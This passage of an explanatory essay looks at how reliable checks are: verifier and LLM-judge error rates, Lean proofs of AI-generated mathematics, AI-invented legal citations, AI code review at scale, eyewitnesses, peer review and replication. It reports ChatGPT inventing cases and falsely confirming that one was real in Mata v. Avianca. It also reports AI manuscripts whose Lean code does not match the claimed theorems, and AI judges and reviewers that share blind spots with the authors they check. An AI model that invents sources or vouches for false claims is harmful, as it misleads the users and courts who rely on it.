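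This seems to conflict with the earlier finding in *Variation in Verification* that strong models' errors are harder to catch. Iyengar's analysis of the same kind of tests also supports that finding. The ordinary tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. But a strong model also writes fewer wrong programs. If 10 per cent of Vicuna's programs and 90 per cent of GPT-4o's were right, and the tests accepted all of these, about 88 per cent of Vicuna's accepted programs would be right, compared with 97 per cent of GPT-4o's.

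A check can also do harm when there is no second attempt. Iyengar describes a coding agent that fixed 32.5 per cent of bugs when it submitted its only attempt at each one unchecked. When a language model screened the attempts first, the figure fell to 25.1 per cent, because it rejected some correct fixes and the agent could not try again. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how much damage the rejected wrong fixes would have done.

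### Adding another check

Checking the accepted candidates again can also improve reliability. If a second verifier has the same error rates as the first but makes its errors independently, the two together accept 81 per cent of right candidates (0.9²) and 4 per cent of wrong ones (0.2²). About 98 per cent of the answers that pass both checks are right when p is 0.7, and about 84 per cent when p is 0.2. However, the two checks together reject 19 per cent of right candidates, compared with 10 per cent for one check.

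If the second verifier makes exactly the same errors as the first, it accepts the same candidates and the figure stays at 91 per cent. Most pairs of verifiers share some of their errors but not all. In the easier case, if the second verifier accepts 90 per cent of the right candidates and half of the wrong ones that the first accepted, about 95 per cent of the remaining answers are right.

Language models that act as judges share many errors, as Davidson and colleagues found with basketball scores. Iyengar examined eight judges on a mathematics test, and on average each accepted about half of the wrong answers. If their errors had been independent, about 15 per cent of the wrong answers would have passed at least six judges, but a third did, so a majority vote over nine judgements was no better than one judgement. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges shared fewer errors,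 and the same vote raised the share of right answers by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points. The benefit of a panel therefore has to be measured for each task.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) introduced Weaver, a system that combines many weak verifiers and gives more weight to the accurate ones. It has few labelled answers to learn from, so it estimates each verifier's accuracy mainly from how often the verifiers agree. Two accurate verifiers should agree more often than two poor ones if their errors are independent. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 87.7 per cent on several reasoning and mathematics tests when Weaver chose among its answers using verifiers of up to about 70 billion parameters. This was close to the score of o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained specifically to reason.

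Weaver's estimates assume that its verifiers are independent. Two verifiers that give high scores to the same long-winded wrong answers will also agree often, and the system may count their shared bias as accuracy. In Iyengar's tests, choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score gave the right answer 86 to 93 per cent of the time in mathematics, compared with about 81 per cent for selection by the judges. On GPQA it was right only about 43 per cent of the time, less than the 46 to 49 per cent from a single judgement. Combining weak checks can work, but anyone using such a system needs some questions with known answers to test whether it works for their task.

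### Proofs that a computer checks

People and AI systems can write mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language, and have a computer verify them. This check accepts almost no wrong answers. Lean relies on a correspondence between proofs and programs, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains. A mathematical statement is a specification, and a proof is a program that meets it.

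A number is even if it is twice some whole number. In Lean, the proof that two even numbers have an even sum is a program. It receives two numbers, with evidence that they equal 2m and 2n, and returns evidence that their sum is even: the number m + n and a proof that 2m + 2n equals 2(m + n). A small part of Lean, called the kernel, checks that each step follows the rules. This check doesn't depend on how plausible the argument sounds, so fluency doesn't help a false argument pass.

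If b is zero, every accepted answer is right, however few of the candidates were. This is why Lean is so useful with a generator that is often wrong. Lean itself can contain faults, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, mentions a past bug that affected its soundness. But the more common problem is that Lean checks only the statement it receives. If someone writes "every natural number less than 0 is prime", Lean will accept a proof, because there are no such numbers to make the statement false. If they meant something else, they will have a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Readers also have to check the code for a placeholder called "sorry", which stands for a missing proof, and for extra axioms that assume part of what the code was supposed to prove.

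On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, giving mathematicians a large amount of such material to examine. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and most took an average of about three hours of computing on the scale of ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors.

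A day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. One contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and the other two depended on it, so a single error undermined all three. The company revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. None of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean version. OpenAI says an internal audit found the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

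About 45 per cent of the papers came with some Lean code, but the code did not always cover the paper's main result. According to a passage from the Xena post quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), around 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code (about 13 per cent) had code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw that the paper "came with Lean code" could easily have concluded that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture.

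A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with both a paper and Lean code. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem may therefore be true even though the paper that people read remains unchecked.

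Bastounis and colleagues also argue that a faithful translation into Lean would require resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose, which no algorithm can do. Their result covers all possible texts, so a mathematician can still compare one theorem with its Lean version, but this requires a person with the expertise to do it. The post *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* accepts that OpenAI has Lean code for a result in quantum physics but argues that the code proves a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the prize problem excludes. If the critic is right, the proof could be correct without solving the prize problem.

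People have limited time to check so many manuscripts. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 in his field and found seven of them relevant, only one of which had been verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious. He wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve. That would help outsiders estimate p, the share of the model's attempts that succeed, and so judge how much to trust an unverified manuscript.

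### Invented cases in court

Lawyers have an easier check than mathematicians do, because anyone with access to a legal database can find out in minutes whether a cited case exists. In the best-known failure to check, *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers for a passenger suing an airline in New York filed a brief in 2023 that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented. Steven Schwartz, one of the lawyers, had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

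Schwartz did check, but with the same model that had made the error, so the check had the same blind spots and added almost nothing. His opponents found the error because they had a reason to check and used a different source.

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions involving material invented by AI. It listed more than 700 by December 2025, most of them from that year. Many involved people who represented themselves and had no lawyer to check their filings. We can't calculate an error rate from the database, because nobody knows how many filings used AI and because invented cases that no one noticed are missing.

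In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a 2025 insurance case in California, a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to a second firm, which put the material into their brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations. About nine of the 27 were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases did not exist. Michael Wilner, the retired judge overseeing the dispute over evidence, wrote that the brief had almost persuaded him. He discovered the problem when he looked up the cases to learn more, and he ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. Involving more people did not add a check, because each could assume that someone else had checked the citations.

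Courts don't always catch the error either. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a divorce case in Georgia, a trial judge signed an order that relied on cases that did not exist. The winning side's lawyer had drafted the order. The appeals court noticed the fake cases and cancelled the order.

Looking up a case shows only that it exists. A real case may not support the point a lawyer cites it for, much as a valid Lean proof may not prove the theorem in the paper. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve real documents before they answer. The tools still gave false or unsupported answers to between 17 and 33 per cent of the questions. These tools date from 2024, and newer ones may do better, but a real case cited for a point it doesn't support is still harder to catch than an invented case, because someone has to read it.

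### Code that outruns its reviewers

Software companies usually have a second person review each code change before it goes into a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to this check at a medium-sized company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

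After ten months, output per developer had roughly doubled. By then, the company's AI tools were involved in about 90 per cent of pull requests. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
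| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total also grew. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were 310 by the end. The number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99, a ninefold increase. People reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but the additional reviews were mostly approvals without comment.

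Despite this, the share of changes that developers later had to reverse stayed flat, and AI-written changes were not followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden fall in quality. Their measures could miss security holes and code that will be hard to maintain, and the company was an unusually favourable place for such an experiment. Human review may also have been catching fewer serious faults than people assumed, or the AI reviewers may have been good at catching them. The study can't distinguish these explanations.

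AI now both writes and reviews much of this code, so its reliability depends on how many of the author's errors the reviewer also misses. The results on language-model judges suggest that this number can be large, but nobody measured it at this company. One direct test is to plant known faults in AI-written changes, then count how many each kind of reviewer finds and how many both miss.

Other companies and projects face the same pressure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites one study in which many AI-generated pull requests received no review at all. In another, of 278,790 review conversations, people needed 11.8 per cent more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code. Although code now takes much less work to generate, people have to do slightly more work to check it.

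### Checks on confident people

Courts and scientific journals exist partly to check people who are sincere, confident and sometimes wrong. Researchers have measured how well several of their checks work.

When police show a witness a lineup, they place the suspect among fillers, people they know to be innocent. Wells, Kovera and colleagues (2020) combined studies of thousands of real lineups in *Policy and Procedure Recommendations for the Collection and Preservation of Eyewitness Identification Evidence*. Witnesses chose the suspect about 41 per cent of the time, a filler about 24 per cent, and nobody the rest of the time. More than a third of the witnesses who chose someone therefore chose a person known to be innocent. The true error rate must be higher, because some of the suspects were innocent too. When a witness chose a filler, the lineup worked as an external check, because it exposed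 the error immediately.

A witness's confidence is more informative than these figures suggest, if the police record it early. John Wixted and Gary Wells concluded in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017) that witnesses who are highly confident at a fair first lineup are usually right. Confidence later in court is a much poorer guide. In *Convicting the Innocent* (2011), the law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people in the United States whom DNA tests cleared after conviction. He found that mistaken witnesses had contributed to 190 of the convictions. He had trial records for 161 of those cases, and 57 per cent of them included a witness who had been unsure at first. Nearly all these witnesses were certain when they testified.

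Two witnesses are better than one only if they have not influenced each other. In *Memory Conformity* (2003), Gabbert, Memon and Allan showed pairs of people films of the same event from different angles, so that each saw details the other could not. After the pairs discussed the event, 71 per cent of people reported at least one detail they could have learned only from their partner. A court that heard both witnesses would seem to have two sources for that detail when it had only one.

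Peer review, in which other scientists read a paper before a journal publishes it, catches fewer errors than its reputation implies. In *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect?* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues put nine major errors into a medical paper and sent it to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, each reviewer found 2.58 of the errors, or about 29 per cent, and a short training course barely helped. If every error were equally easy to find and reviewers worked independently, three reviewers would together find about 64 per cent. They would find fewer if some errors were hard for everyone.

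Some papers are too long or difficult for reviewers to check. The mathematician Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, to a leading journal. After years, the journal's reviewers could not certify the whole proof, The Indian Express recounts. Hales then led a project, completed in 2014, that verified the proof by computer using proof programs similar to Lean.

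Replication is a stronger test, because someone repeats the experiment instead of reading about it. For *Estimating the Reproducibility of Psychological Science* (2015), the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 published psychology studies. The share with statistically significant results fell from 97 per cent in the original studies to 36 per cent in the replications.

Some of the other 64 per cent of findings may still be true, because replications can also give wrong results. Suppose replications succeed for 90 per cent of real effects and 5 per cent of false ones. A success rate of 36 per cent then implies that about 36 per cent of the original findings were real. If the real effects were smaller than first reported, replications might detect only 60 per cent of them, and the same success rate would imply that about 56 per cent of the findings were real. In both cases, over 90 per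 cent of the findings that replicated would be real. A successful replication is good evidence that an effect exists, while one failed replication is weaker evidence that it does not.

### When to trust which check

Internal checks are better at exposing contradictions than at confirming answers, because a person or a model can repeat the same mistake when checking. They are most trustworthy when the person or model has the relevant knowledge and the likely error is a slip, such as a miscounted letter or a dropped minus sign. A person can improve the check by solving the problem a different way, and a model can improve it by writing out its steps. Confidence is also useful if someone has compared it with accuracy on similar questions, as researchers have for fresh eyewitness identifications and some models.

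An external check is necessary when the answer depends on a fact that the person or model may not have, such as a citation, a drug dose or what someone did last weekend. Thinking harder would not have helped Mr. K. or Schwartz's chatbot. The check has to test the claim that matters, so a lawyer should read the case as well as confirm that it exists, and a mathematician should compare the Lean statement with the theorem. The check should also draw on a different source, because a second chatbot with similar training, or a colleague who has already heard the answer, may be less independent than a simple database search.

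How much checking is enough depends on how much harm an error would do. If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, acting on an answer is worthwhile only when it is more than 90 per cent likely to be right, by the same reasoning as in penalty scoring. When 70 per cent of the candidates are right, one check of the kind in the first example is just enough. When only 20 per cent are right, three independent checks are needed, because a candidate that passes two is 84 per cent likely to be right and one that passes three is 96 per cent likely.

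Checks that take little effort should usually come before those that take more. With 1,000 candidates of which 200 are right, an automatic verifier of the same kind would reduce the pile to 340 before an expert had to read anything. The expert would still need to read those 340, because 160 of them would be wrong. The designers of AlphaEvolve and of the hallucinated proteins used computers in this way to reject most candidates early.

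Sometimes neither kind of check is very reliable. P.S. could not work out by reflection why his left hand had chosen a shovel, and nobody else could have told him without the researchers' record. A confident explanation of why a civilisation fell, or a forecast for 50 years from now, is just as hard to check if everyone who judges it has read the same books. Asking more people or models will mostly measure how widely they share a belief. A speaker can honestly offer such an answer as a conjecture, say what evidence would count against it, and avoid basing on it any decision that would be disastrous if it were wrong.
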